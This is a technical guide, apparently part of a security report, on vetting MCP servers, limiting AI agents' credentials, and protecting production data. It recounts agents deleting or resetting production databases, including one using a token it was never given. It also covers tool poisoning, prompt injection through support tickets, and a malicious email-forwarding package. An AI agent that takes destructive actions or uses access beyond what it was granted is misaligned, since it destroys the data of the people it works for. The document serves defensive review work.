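A different kind of mistake occurred in July 2026. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one at PocketOS. The developer had connected the agent directly to a website's production database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent worked through a command line, again with no MCP server in the published account.

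The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. To do so, the command empties and rebuilds a disposable "shadow" database, but the agent gave it the production database instead. The command rebuilt the production database from outdated files, resetting all 22 tables. Two tables disappeared because the files didn't include them. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

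The agent then stopped, checked the damage and reported it to the developer. Backups and other sources covered much but not all of the data, and the developer had to rebuild parts of the site. It was a personal project, so the consequences were much smaller than at PocketOS.

This agent requested a comparison, unlike the PocketOS agent, which requested a deletion. The danger came from one of the comparison's inputs, so the inventory also needs to record operations that empty or overwrite something as a side effect. An agent with a general-purpose command line shouldn't also have a credential that can write to production.

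All three agents could access production data while working on other tasks. The incident reports are too few, and rely too heavily on the people affected, to show whether newer models make such mistakes less often.

### Why 188 cases don't give a rate

The largest collection of such incidents is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera. It draws on 7,246 public records dated from September 2023 to May 2026, gathered from incident databases, security news, research and online discussions. The researchers used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and sort them into groups, and reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases, including 188 in which an agent harmed an organization without an outside attacker.

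Elsewhere, the same report defines the 188 differently, as cases that directly involved companies' production environments. Its three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents. The total of 218 matches neither 188 nor 344, and the report doesn't explain whether some incidents are counted twice. The largest subgroup is the deletion of data or code, with 65 incidents.

Some individual entries are also doubtful. One is an exposed customer database at Sears Home Services, which Halamish and Tokarev trace to badly configured storage or access controls, not to an agent's actions. They also say PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Crane and Railway had both announced the recovery a month earlier.

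Even a perfect list of incidents couldn't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed without incident. Public reports also favour dramatic failures. Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies keep many incidents quiet, which is plausible, but some listed entries are doubtful, so the true number could be higher or lower than the number listed. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More public interest in such stories may also have contributed.

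The collection shows that the PocketOS accident wasn't unique, and it gives reviewers examples of what can go wrong. But reviewers can't use it to estimate, even roughly, how likely a particular connection is to delete data.

### Five safeguards and the operations they cover

A reviewer can choose a safeguard for each destructive operation in the inventory. This table applies five of them to the two incidents from 2026, based on how the deletions happened:

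| Safeguard | PocketOS | July 2026 database |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the operation out of the adapter | No help, because the agent called the API itself | No help, because the agent used a command line |
| Soft delete | Crane could have restored the volume himself | No help if it covers volumes but not the tables inside them |
| Stage the change for review | Helps if the API can't bypass the review | Helps if the reviewer sees that the comparison will empty a database |
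| Confirmation outside the model | Helps if the person recognises the production volume | Helps if the request names the database it will empty |
| Backups under another credential | Limits the loss to changes since the last backup | The same |

The easiest safeguard is to leave a destructive operation out of the adapter. The earlier count of official servers suggests that many adapters work with few delete operations or none. Somebody then has to do the remaining deletions by hand, such as clearing out old test volumes.

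Leaving out deletion tools does not protect data if the agent can delete it another way. When Railway announced its first MCP server, which had no deletion tools, it warned that coding agents could still run commands. The same announcement described an agent's ability to fall back on Railway's command-line program if the MCP server failed as an advantage. This is convenient for harmless tasks, but it also means that a missing tool may not stop the agent. After the PocketOS incident, Abdelwahab wrote that the newer MCP server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because the set includes destructive tools and an agent may not be limited to it.

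### How a soft delete can fail

A soft delete is probably the best default for any deletion that has to remain available, because it works even if the agent misbehaves and nobody notices the mistake in advance. But the service has to store the data for longer, and a customer who wants something erased quickly has to wait. Railway doesn't let customers shorten its 48-hour window, so an agent can't delete a volume and then remove the option to restore it.

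Somebody has to notice the deletion in time. At PocketOS, a 48-hour window starting on Friday afternoon would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company that doesn't work at weekends might not find out until Monday. Railway emails a restoration link when someone deletes a volume, so the reviewer should check who receives that email and whether they read it at weekends.

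Other operations can destroy the same data without triggering the soft delete. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) includes a reply telling a customer that a deleted volume can be recovered for 48 hours but a wiped one can't. A command that empties the tables leaves the volume in place, so the service has no deleted volume to restore.

A soft delete can also confuse whoever requested it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (August 2026), meirelon reported that Railway confirmed a deletion but still listed the volume. The customer assumed the deletion had failed and tried again in several ways. Railway explained that the volume was still in its 48-hour waiting period before permanent deletion. The dashboard shows volumes only alongside the service that uses them, so it didn't show this detached one, and the customer couldn't see or cancel the pending deletion there.

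An agent could make the same mistake. If an adapter reports that a volume is deleted and the next listing still includes it, the model may repeat the call or try something more drastic. Meirelon suggested the message should say that the volume is queued for deletion and that Railway will keep it for 48 hours. A thin adapter could easily include this, along with the deadline and instructions for restoring the volume.

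### Review and confirmation by a person

Staging means the agent prepares a change but someone else applies it. Railway's dashboard can collect several changes and show the differences before anyone applies them. In an example from Railway's *Point-in-time recovery*, a customer switches off a backup feature on a single database. Railway stages the deletion of the stored backups but changes nothing until the customer reviews the plan and clicks "Deploy". The customer can also remove the deletion from the plan and keep the backups.

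Staging causes delays, since an agent working overnight has to wait until someone reviews its changes. That person may also miss the change that matters in a long list. Staging fails if the agent can approve its own plan. Railway's current MCP server includes a tool that applies staged changes. The company marks it as destructive and expects the user's software to prompt for confirmation, but if the software doesn't, the agent can both propose and apply a deletion. The reviewer should check whether the credential that prepares changes can also apply them.

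Confirmation outside the model requires a person to approve a deletion before it happens. Crane called for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, such as one sent by text message or email. Asking for the volume's name works only if a person has to type it somewhere the agent can't.

This safeguard interrupts work, and it would break scripts that delete things without a person present. Abdelwahab points out that automated deployment systems rely on the API carrying out a valid request immediately. A service could avoid breaking these scripts by requiring confirmation only for requests made with agents' credentials, as long as agents can't use a script's token as the PocketOS agent did.

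People also get used to confirmation prompts. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026), a customer typed a volume's name into a confirmation dialog, saw the volume still listed and tried to delete it by several other routes. The customer meant to delete that volume, but the same project contained a live production volume called "postgres-volume", whose name differed only by a short suffix. After several attempts, typing a name can become routine, and names this similar are easy to mix up.

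A confirmation is more useful if it shows what the person is about to lose. For a volume, it could show the environment, the service that uses it, the amount of data and the time of the last change. It also helps to reserve confirmations for irreversible operations, so that people see fewer of them. Glama's *Railway Guardrail MCP* listing describes a community adapter that follows this principle. It sorts operations by how dangerous they are, works only in staging, stops at irreversible actions and records who requested and who approved each action. These limits apply only to calls through the adapter, so the agent must still not have access to its Railway token.

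### What MCP's labels can't do

MCP's annotations for destructive and read-only tools, described earlier, only help the client decide when to show a confirmation dialog. If the user approves or the client doesn't ask, the client sends the server an ordinary tool call.

Labeling a tool "destructive" doesn't change how the server runs its code or how the API checks the credential. A call to the tool succeeds if the credential permits it, even if no person saw a dialog. *MCP authorization patterns*, from the authorization software vendor AuthZed, reports that the maintainers of MCP warn against treating the labels as enforcement. An attacker who can contact the server directly can also bypass the client's dialog.

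In its documentation, Railway promises a prompt only from "clients that respect these hints", so it can't guarantee that a user will see one. A deletion through the same MCP server might require confirmation in one editor but run immediately in another, or in the same editor after the user switches on automatic approval.

The labels are still useful because an accurate one helps a well-designed client ask the user to confirm a deletion but not a search. The reviewer can test this by calling a labelled tool from each client the company uses, on disposable data and with the same settings employees have. If an operation must never run without approval, the server or the API has to refuse the call until it receives proof of approval from somewhere other than the model.

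At PocketOS, a label couldn't have triggered even a dialog, because the agent didn't use an MCP tool.

### Backups that the agent can't delete

Of the five safeguards, only backups would have limited the loss in both incidents without anyone spotting the mistake first. They protect the data only if the agent's credential can't delete them too. The same token may be able to delete a backup in the same account, even if it is on a different disk.

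Railway's guide recommends three kinds of protection for an important database:

- **Volume backups** are snapshots that Railway can take daily, weekly or monthly. Customers can restore them only in the same project and environment.
- **Point-in-time recovery** can return a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, but only from the time the customer switched it on. It suits cases like the one in July 2026, where the volume survives but its tables don't.
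- **Exported copies** are files that the customer can store anywhere, including with another company.

Only exported copies survive the deletion of the whole project, but the guide's example for automating exports starts by creating the storage in the same project. The guide also mentions storage outside Railway, which is safer here because a token for the whole Railway account can't reach it. The job that makes the copies needs permission to add files but not to delete old ones, and its credential must not be in any file the coding agent can read.

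Storing the copies costs little. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month, so keeping ten copies of a 20-gigabyte database, spanning a few weeks, would cost about $3 a month before compression and transfer charges. Setting up the copies and checking that they restore is the larger burden.

Backups most often fail because they are old or unusable. PocketOS had a surviving copy, but it was missing three months of bookings. The guide recommends regularly restoring a copy into a scratch database and recording how long the restore took and how old the copy was. If the restore takes four hours and the copy is a day old, a deletion will cause about four hours of downtime and the loss of up to a day of data. Whoever approves the agent's access can then decide whether the business could survive that.

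## Judging a community-built server before installing it

Anyone who installs a community-built MCP server runs a stranger's code with their company's credential. A flaw in that code can let a caller bypass the limits a reviewer has set, and a dishonest author can ignore them.

Published audits differ widely on how common such problems are. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reported that existing security scanners class 96.89% of servers as risky.

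Four other audits help to explain the gap. Two come from the security company Trend Micro. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI agents to search about 19,000 code repositories. *Stars Don't Save You*, from the company's research arm, TrendAI, matched the results to directory listings for 9,695 servers. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) sent test requests to live servers on the internet. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of servers in the official MCP registry.

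| Audit | Sample | What counted as a problem | Checking by hand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 repositories | Any vulnerability alert from a general code checker | Only of how they grouped the alerts | 7.2% of servers |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories | A flaw an attacker could exploit, not counting a missing login | 438 findings | 93 real flaws; an estimated 3.1% to 8.6% of repositories |
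| TrendAI | 9,695 servers | Any issue from the AI search, unless the only one was a missing login | Random spot checks | 23.3% of servers |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | A flaw that test requests revealed | All 68 reported flaws | 68 flaws |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers' code | A match with one of 31 patterns | 294 findings and 120 files without any | 11.1% with a high-severity finding, about 7.6% after correction |
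| Chen and colleagues | A collection of 64,611 servers | Any "risky" rating from existing scanners | A sample of alerts | 96.89% of servers |

### What the percentages count

The 7.2% figure is the oldest, and it comes from fewer servers than later papers suggest. Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 servers in the first half of 2025 but scanned only the 583 with at least ten GitHub stars. Their code checker, SonarQube, reported 277 vulnerabilities in 42 of them. Half of those 42 servers had exposed credentials, such as an API key left in the code. Five repositories had more than five vulnerabilities each, and 85% of the vulnerabilities in those five were in deployment files. All five belonged to larger products that had added MCP as an extra feature, so the 7.2% is weak evidence about flaws in the code that handles tool calls.

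TrendAI's AI search reported at least one issue in 5,832 of the 9,695 servers (60%). For 3,573 of these, the only issue was a missing login, which TrendAI doesn't consider alarming by itself. TrendAI excludes them from the total it uses, which is 2,259 affected servers (23%). It calls the 4,982 remaining issues "confirmed", but that can't mean a person confirmed each one. The earlier search confirmed only 93 by hand.

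Padilla's 68 vulnerabilities rest on better evidence. Padilla reviewed every one and reproduced the most serious on the live server, although no second researcher checked the results. The study doesn't report how many servers the vulnerabilities came from, but at most about 16% of the 414 servers had one of them. The sample also excludes servers that run on a user's own machine, which may be the majority. The study gives larger counts for individual flaw types, such as command injection on 38 servers, but these are unreviewed results from the testing program, which Padilla treats as estimates.

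Reported rates of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model, depend heavily on the detector. Hasan and colleagues ran a specialised scanner on 73 servers and reported potential poisoning in four (5.5%). Padilla's program reported it on 47 of 414 (11%). Kraishan found none in 14,353.

Part of the difference is that Padilla's category also covers tool lists that change during a session. False alarms probably explain some of the rest. Cankurt, in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, scanned 33 local servers and got eight prompt-injection alerts, all triggered by ordinary instructions to call one tool before another. Kraishan's patterns can't detect disguised instructions, so a count of zero doesn't prove that the registry is free of poisoned tools, though blatant ones do seem to be very rare there.

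### From 17,558 AI findings to 93 real flaws

Oliveira and Fiser are unusually open about how many of their AI agents' findings were wrong. Their search went through these steps:

| Step | Findings left |
|---|---:|
| A Gemini-based agent searches all the code | 17,558 |
| The same model removes obvious mistakes | just over 15,000 |
| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
| An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the sample | 438 |
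| People review what is left | 93 |

The Claude-based agent kept 19% of the sampled findings. People then rejected almost four out of five of those, leaving about 4% of the sample. Without this human review, 19% would have looked like a reasonable estimate of the share of findings that were real.

In more than half of the 438 reports, the agent ignored the surrounding code. For example, it reported a flaw that would let someone write to a database when the server already offered a way to do that. In another 17%, it reported a missing login, although the researchers had told it not to report those. About 5% described real flaws that were very unlikely to matter in practice. Newer models would probably raise fewer false alarms, but none of these audits measured that.

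Oliveira and Fiser estimate that between 600 and 1,650 repositories contain an exploitable flaw, most likely about 770. They got 770 by multiplying the 4.1% by 19,000 repositories, but 4.1% is a share of findings, and there were only about 15,000 findings. The correct product is a little over 600 flaws. Since some repositories have more than one, at most about 3% of repositories are affected. If the Claude-based agent wrongly discarded 40% of the real flaws, their pessimistic assumption, the share could be about 5%. The mistake has little effect on the estimate because the number of findings happens to be close to the number of repositories.

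### Why the two MCPZoo figures can't be multiplied

MCPZoo, a collection by Chen and colleagues, contains more than 37,000 servers that researchers can run and test, up from just over ten thousand when Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) described an early version in *MCPZoo*. Scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers, and fewer than half of the alerts that the researchers checked by hand were real. Multiplying these two figures doesn't give the share of servers that are vulnerable, because the first is a share of servers and the second is a share of alerts.

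Suppose scanners flag 100 servers with four alerts each, and half of the 400 alerts are real. All 100 servers have a problem if each has two real alerts, but only 50 do if the real alerts are all on the same 50 servers. The number can be much lower if some servers have far more alerts than others. If 99 servers have one false alert each and the last server has 99 real ones, half of the alerts are still real, but only one server has a problem.

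Alerts aren't independent, because a badly written rule goes wrong in the same way on every tool it matches. If they were independent, and each had a 40% chance of being real, the earlier formula for repeated injection attempts would give a server with five alerts a 92% chance of at least one real problem.

To find the share of vulnerable servers, researchers would have to sample servers instead of alerts, check every alert on each server, and search some unflagged servers for flaws the scanners missed. They would also have to decide which real problems are serious enough to count.

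Kraishan corrects the share of servers with each type of flaw separately, using a hand-checked sample with at most one finding per server. For example, only 7 of the 42 sampled command injection findings were real, so the share of servers with that flaw drops from 1.06% to 0.18%. The corrected figures are probably a little low, because a server with several findings of one type is free of that flaw only if all of them are wrong. Most of the corrected 7.6% comes from servers that accept connections without proper restrictions. The other high-severity types add up to only about 0.7%.

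An even stricter method gives the lowest figure. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a program that checks whether a tool's input can reach a dangerous operation, then tries to trigger the flaw to confirm it. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) reports that this program found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities in roughly 40,000 repositories. Even if each was in a different repository, that is under 0.3% of them. But the program looks for only one family of flaws, and the count leaves out any it couldn't trigger.

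It seems reasonable to guess that a few percent of servers have an exploitable coding flaw, but this average doesn't help much in deciding whether to install a particular one.

### What a clean scan can miss

A clean scan result can be more dangerous than a false alarm, which wastes a reviewer's time. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner on 1,907 agent sessions, including some in which the researchers had tampered with the server. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered cases and 16.3% of the clean ones, so an alert was no evidence of tampering.

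The researchers ran the scanner offline with its built-in text patterns, and it inspected only the list of tools that a server advertises. It missed reworded instructions and changes made only in the code. The paper compares the scanner with the researchers' own detectors, so they had some reason to want it to do poorly. But any scanner that reads only tool descriptions will miss changes elsewhere in the code.

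Some risks come from a server's permissions or default settings rather than from flaws in its code. While setting up servers for their scan, Hasan and colleagues noticed that one for Apple's Notes app needed access to the user's whole disk, and that another approved sensitive operations automatically by default. Their MCP scanner flagged neither problem.

### Old flaws with a model supplying the inputs

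Most of the coding flaws in these audits are familiar from older software. In command injection, a server builds a command from a tool's input without checking it, so part of the input can run as a separate command. In path traversal, a file path in the input leads outside the folder the tool is supposed to stay in. In server-side request forgery, a server fetches any address it receives, including internal ones an outsider couldn't reach, such as a cloud provider's service for issuing credentials. In SQL injection, an input changes a database query instead of just supplying a value for it.

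Of the 93 flaws Oliveira and Fiser confirmed, 26% were SQL injection, 22.5% were code execution, and 19% were path traversal. The code execution flaws were often in servers that wrap a well-known command-line program.

These flaws matter more when a model supplies the inputs. Outsiders usually can't contact a server that runs only on an employee's laptop, but they can send a support ticket that the agent reads. If the model passes a malicious value from the ticket to a flawed tool, that value can run as a command on the employee's machine.

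*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that prompt injection and ordinary coding flaws in MCP servers have a common cause: the servers don't properly check the data passing through their tools.

One reason to treat the count of 93 with some caution is that Oliveira and Fiser set aside some flaws in local servers, because an attacker with direct access to the server would already be a bigger problem. They acknowledge that some of these flaws may still be exploitable, and describe an attacker who redirects the agent's requests to a malicious model. Injected text is probably an easier way to exploit them, so some could be serious for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

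If the agent already has a terminal, command injection in another tool gives an attacker almost nothing new. The same flaw in a note-taking tool is much worse, because nobody expected that tool to run commands and the inventory doesn't list that ability.

### Stars, activity and badges

Reviewers who can't read the code often judge it by its popularity instead. TrendAI found that servers with more GitHub stars had about as many issues on average as servers with fewer. The average also varied little with development activity, except that it was highest for repositories with no recorded changes, most of which were copies of other projects.

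These averages may exclude servers without issues. If so, they measure how many issues an affected server has, but not whether a popular server is less likely to be affected.

Kraishan tests this more directly and finds almost no correlation between stars and findings (0.008, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect match). High-severity findings were least common in the most popular tenth of servers (7.5%) and most common in the second-least popular tenth (18.6%), with no clear order in between. These scanner results have not been corrected for false alarms.

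In Kraishan's model, the odds of a high-severity finding are about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for a server of the same size and age with none. But popular servers tend to have more code, and more code means more findings. Almost half of the scanned servers have no stars, so the count can't help a reviewer choose between them. Recent maintenance and a declared licence made no reliable difference.

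Verification badges are also weak evidence that a server is safe. TrendAI found no significant difference in the average number of issues between verified and unverified servers. Some directories call a server "verified" after inspecting its code, others after confirming who owns it, and others after looking at its stars and visitor numbers. A badge that confirms the owner can help catch an impostor, but it isn't evidence that the code is safe.

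The evidence is slightly better for official servers, which come from the company whose product they connect to. Hasan and colleagues found no vulnerabilities in the 61 official servers they scanned, although about five would have been affected at the other servers' rate of about 8%. But their checker mostly finds mistakes like exposed keys, and the Asana case shows that an official server can have a serious fault of another kind. TrendAI also found SQL injection vulnerabilities in several servers from a vendor that sells connections to companies' financial and staff systems.

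Oliveira and Fiser suggest AI-written code as another warning sign. They found traces of it in 42.6% of the 68 repositories with confirmed flaws, and estimate that at least 20% of all repositories contain some. This evidence seems too weak to base a decision on, because the sample is small and the traces include emoji and long comments, which people also write.

### Servers that change under the same name

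Even a careful review covers only the server as it was that day. The official registry keeps the description, package list and any network addresses for each published version, so Kraishan could compare versions for 8,900 servers that had more than one version.

Just over half of the servers (51.1%) had changed at least one of these things. In 40.6%, something changed while the identifiers stayed the same, which Kraishan calls silent drift. Most of this is probably harmless, since a reworded description counts as a change and 36.4% of the servers had changed their descriptions.

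A smaller group of 370 servers (4.2% of all 8,900) deserves more attention. These servers kept their registry name but moved a network address to a different host, so requests to that address now go to a different machine, possibly run by someone else. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify people who installed the server earlier. The share among remote servers is presumably higher, because the 8,900 include servers with no network address to move.

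Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Servers with silent drift had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan attributes both the drift and the findings to careless development, which is plausible, but the data can't confirm it.

The registry doesn't record a server's tools, so if a server gained a tool for deleting customer records, its registry entry might look the same.

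A company can pin a local server, which means installing one exact version and refusing automatic updates. It can't pin a remote server that someone else runs, because the owner can change the code at any time without changing the address. Kraishan suggests that the user's software should record the host and the package's fingerprint, a short value computed from its contents, when it first connects. The software could then warn the user if either changes.

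A remote server may also disappear. Padilla found that 193 of 464 live servers were gone three days later, though many of those 193 were probably temporary test copies.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, a server called "postmark-mcp" turned malicious after its first release. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, had put the code for its own MCP server on GitHub. Someone else copied that code and published the copy on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages.

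Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, reports that the package worked normally through version 1.0.15. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address on the developer's domain. Those emails could include invoices, internal memos and password resets.

The usual safeguards would have done little to stop this. The server had a valid token, and a blind copy is a normal feature of email. The server added the extra recipient itself, so a dialog showing the model's request would not have included it. A scanner that reads only tool descriptions would have found nothing. The model received an accurate message that the email had been sent.

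Accounts differ on how much reason developers had to trust the package. Koi says the tool had become part of developers' daily work and warns that a package can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to September 17. If both dates are right, all fifteen harmless versions appeared within about two days. A version number like 1.0.15 is weak evidence of long maintenance because anyone can produce one in an afternoon.

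The amount of stolen email is also uncertain. Koi, which sells software for detecting such packages, assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and from that estimated about 300 organizations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It admits that this is guesswork.

The developer didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. The deletion stopped new downloads but left installed copies running. Affected users had to remove the package themselves and replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email. OSV, a public vulnerability database, added an entry for the package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on September 26.

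Checking who owned the package would have been the simplest protection. Postmark said it had never published its MCP server on npm before the incident, so someone who started from Postmark's documentation would have had no reason to install this package. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have prevented the blind copies, but the company using the package would still have been running an impostor's code.

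The genuine server also needs periodic review. According to Postmark, it grew from four tools to 24 in about a year. A company that approved the original version for sending email and has since updated it without checking may now be giving its agent 20 tools that nobody reviewed.

### An order for the review

It makes sense to start with the quick checks, because some of them can end the review.

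1. **Source and owner.** Start from the documentation of the company whose API the server uses and follow its link. If the company has no server of its own, find out who controls the repository and whether the published package contains the same code. Then search for known vulnerabilities under the server's exact name, since a general search returns too much. When the researchers behind *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* searched the US vulnerability database for "MCP", only 35 of the 116 entries directly concerned open-source MCP servers. Finding nothing may just mean that nobody has looked.

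2. **Pinned version.** Record the exact version and its fingerprint, do the same for the packages it depends on, and turn off automatic updates. For a remote server, record the host and ask the owner how they announce changes.

3. **Tools and credentials.** Make the inventory for this version and read the code while doing so. This is often less work than it sounds. The median server in the sample from Hasan and colleagues had about 925 lines of code in nine files. Look for places where an input ends up in a command, a file path, a web address or a database query. Also look for addresses and recipients written into the code, which is how a reader could have spotted the change in postmark-mcp.

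4. **Scanner alerts, checked by hand.** For each alert, work out whether the model could supply the input and what an attacker would gain that the agent can't already do. Some types of alert deserve more trust than others. In Kraishan's sample, 93% of the alerts about unpinned packages were correct, compared with 17% of those about command injection. A program that tries to confirm each flaw is worth the wait if one is available, since *VIPER-MCP* took about 15 minutes per server on average.

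5. **Another check on every update.** Compare the new code and tool list with the approved ones, and repeat the earlier steps for whatever has changed. Pinning also keeps out security fixes, so somebody has to watch for new vulnerability reports and decide when to move to a newer version.

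## Choosing narrower credentials and where to enforce limits

After approving a server, a company still has to decide how much access the agent gets and what will enforce that limit. A rule such as "never delete a production volume" could go in the model's instructions, the adapter, a gateway between agents and servers, the credential or the API. These places differ in how much information is available and how easily an agent can bypass the rule.

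### Five places for a limit

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off between placing a check close to the model and placing it close to the data. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. The table below adds a question raised by the PocketOS incident, in which the agent found a token that nobody had given it for the job.

| Place | Information available there | What it can stop | If the agent finds another token |
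|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | The whole conversation, including the task | Nothing for certain, though some bad calls become less likely | No protection if the model ignores them |
| Adapter | The tool and its inputs, and the user if the server verifies one | Any call through the adapter | The agent can call the API directly |
| Gateway | Every request sent through it, with the details in each token | Forbidden tools, or calls by people who may not use them | The agent avoids it unless the network blocks other routes to the API |
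| Credential | What its issuer knew when creating it | Anything outside its scope, by any route | The other token's limits apply instead |
| API | The operation, the resource and the token's owner | Any call, from any program | Rules for all callers still apply, but permission checks use the other token |

Instructions are useful for judgements that nobody can write as code, such as whether an email is polite. They are poorly suited to rules that must never fail, because injected text reaches the model the same way the instructions do.

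An adapter can check inputs as well as tool names, but somebody has to add these checks to a thin adapter. For example, it could refuse to delete any volume that isn't on a list of test volumes. Surapani and colleagues describe Progent, a research system that checks the tool name and inputs of every call against written rules.

The current MCP revision makes gateways easier to build. Every HTTP request to a server must now carry the method and the tool's name in headers, so a gateway can authorize calls without reading the message, according to Model Context Protocol. A rule based on the tool's name can block all volume deletions, but it can't distinguish a test volume from a production one. An option to copy chosen tool inputs into headers would help if the server's developer uses it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server must also reject any request whose headers don't match its message,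 because otherwise a caller could name a harmless tool in the header and a deletion in the message.

Surapani and colleagues also include the operating system as a place to enforce limits, since it can restrict the files, programs and network addresses available to the agent. It can't determine whether a payment fits the user's task, but it can keep the agent away from files that contain other tokens, which none of the places in the table does. They recommend using several layers together. If a company has time for only two, the best pair is probably a narrow credential and a machine without any broader ones, because neither depends on the model's behaviour.

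### Railway's four kinds of access

Railway offers three kinds of token, plus OAuth. Suppose a company has three workspaces, each with four projects, and each project has a production and a staging environment. An employee with access to all of them wants to connect an agent.

| Access | What it covers | Environments within reach |
|---|---|---:|
| Account token | Everything the employee can use, in every workspace | 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 |
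| Workspace token | One workspace | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Project token | One environment in one project | 1 |
| OAuth | The workspaces or projects the employee selects | 2 for one project, up to 24 |

The project row follows Railway's *Public API*, which limits every project token to one environment. Abdelwahab describes this limit as optional. Without it, a token for the whole project would reach two environments.

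Users can easily create the broadest token by accident. In Railway's dashboard, selecting "No workspace" creates an account token, the broadest type, but the label could easily sound like the most restrictive choice. The token in the PocketOS incident was an account token. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the dashboard didn't make the right choice obvious and says Railway will revisit the design.

A workspace token can also let employees bypass limits on their access. Railway lets a company use access groups to control which projects an employee can open. But a workspace token covers all of the workspace's resources, and Railway says users can share it with teammates. An employee whose account can open only one project could therefore use a shared token to reach all eight environments.

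With OAuth, the employee can grant a program access as a viewer, member or admin, and according to Railway, the program never gets a higher level than the employee has. For an agent that only needs to read logs, viewer access to one project may be safer than a project token, even though the viewer access covers two environments instead of one. OAuth access tokens also expire after an hour. However, Railway says that an OAuth access token can keep working for up to an hour after the user cancels the program's access, whereas deleting an API token takes effect immediately.

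### What the narrowest token still permits

A project token may still allow the most damaging operation, deleting a volume. In *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, 0xsikipon reports that project tokens can create, update and delete volumes but can't rename them. This is one customer's report, and Railway hadn't replied to it. The token limits the agent to one environment instead of 24, but if the report is right, a token for the production environment could still delete the production database.

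A project token is most useful when the agent works in staging and the token covers only staging. A request to delete a production volume should then fail, regardless of why the agent sent it.

Narrow tokens also create extra work by blocking some legitimate changes. Renaming a volume with one fails because the request doesn't specify an environment, so Railway can't check it against the token. 0xsikipon's only workaround is to use a workspace or account token. In *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, a customer similarly reports that some changes to a service's settings need a workspace token. In the example company, switching tokens to rename one volume would give the agent access to eight environments instead of one. It would be better for a person to make these rare changes by hand.

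### Binding a token to one service

Scopes limit what a token can do, but not necessarily which services accept it. If a malicious MCP server receives a token that other services also accept, it can use the token to access those services.

Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, in *RFC 8707*, define a way to prevent this, called a resource indicator. It involves an authorization server, the program that signs users in and issues tokens. In MCP, the process works like this:

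1. The client contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find its authorization server.
2. The client asks the authorization server for a token and includes the MCP server's address as the "resource".
3. The user signs in and agrees. The authorization server issues a token that lists the MCP server as its audience, meaning the service it is for.
4. The client sends the token with every request.
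5. The MCP server checks that the token lists it as the audience, and rejects the request if not.

A dishonest server can still misuse whatever the token allows at that server, but an honest server elsewhere will reject the token.

The third step is the weak point. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to name the server and the server to check the token's audience, but Campbell and colleagues only recommend that the authorization server restrict the token. *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2026), a draft standard from March 2026, says that some authorization servers may ignore the resource and issue an unrestricted token, and that the client has no standard way to find out. An MCP server that follows the rules would reject such a token and the connection would fail, which might lead a developer in a hurry to remove the audience check.

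The address should also be specific. If one host serves many organizations, Campbell and colleagues recommend including the part of the address that identifies the organization, so that a token for one doesn't work at another. They also encourage clients to name only one service per token. If a token names both a calendar service and a contacts service, either service could use it at the other.

### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

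The audience check creates a problem for an adapter. The employee's token is for the MCP server, so the server can't use it at the API behind it, and MCP forbids forwarding it anyway. Token Exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define, lets the server get a suitable one. Suppose an employee asks an agent for last month's expenses:

1. The MCP server receives the employee's token and checks it.
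2. The server logs in to the authorization server and sends the employee's token as the "subject token", which identifies the person the request is for.
3. It can add an "actor token", which identifies whoever is acting for that person, such as the agent. It also names the expenses API and asks only for permission to read.
4. The authorization server applies its own policy. If it agrees, it issues a new token for the expenses API, perhaps valid for just a minute.
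5. The MCP server calls the API with the new token.

The new token can identify both the employee and the agent, or only the employee. Jones and colleagues call the first case delegation and the second impersonation. At the API, an impersonation token is indistinguishable from one the employee is using directly. The actor token is optional, and the authorization server determines which type of token to issue. A reviewer should therefore ask to see a decoded test token instead of accepting "we use Token Exchange" as an answer, and check whether the actor in the token is the agent or just the MCP server.

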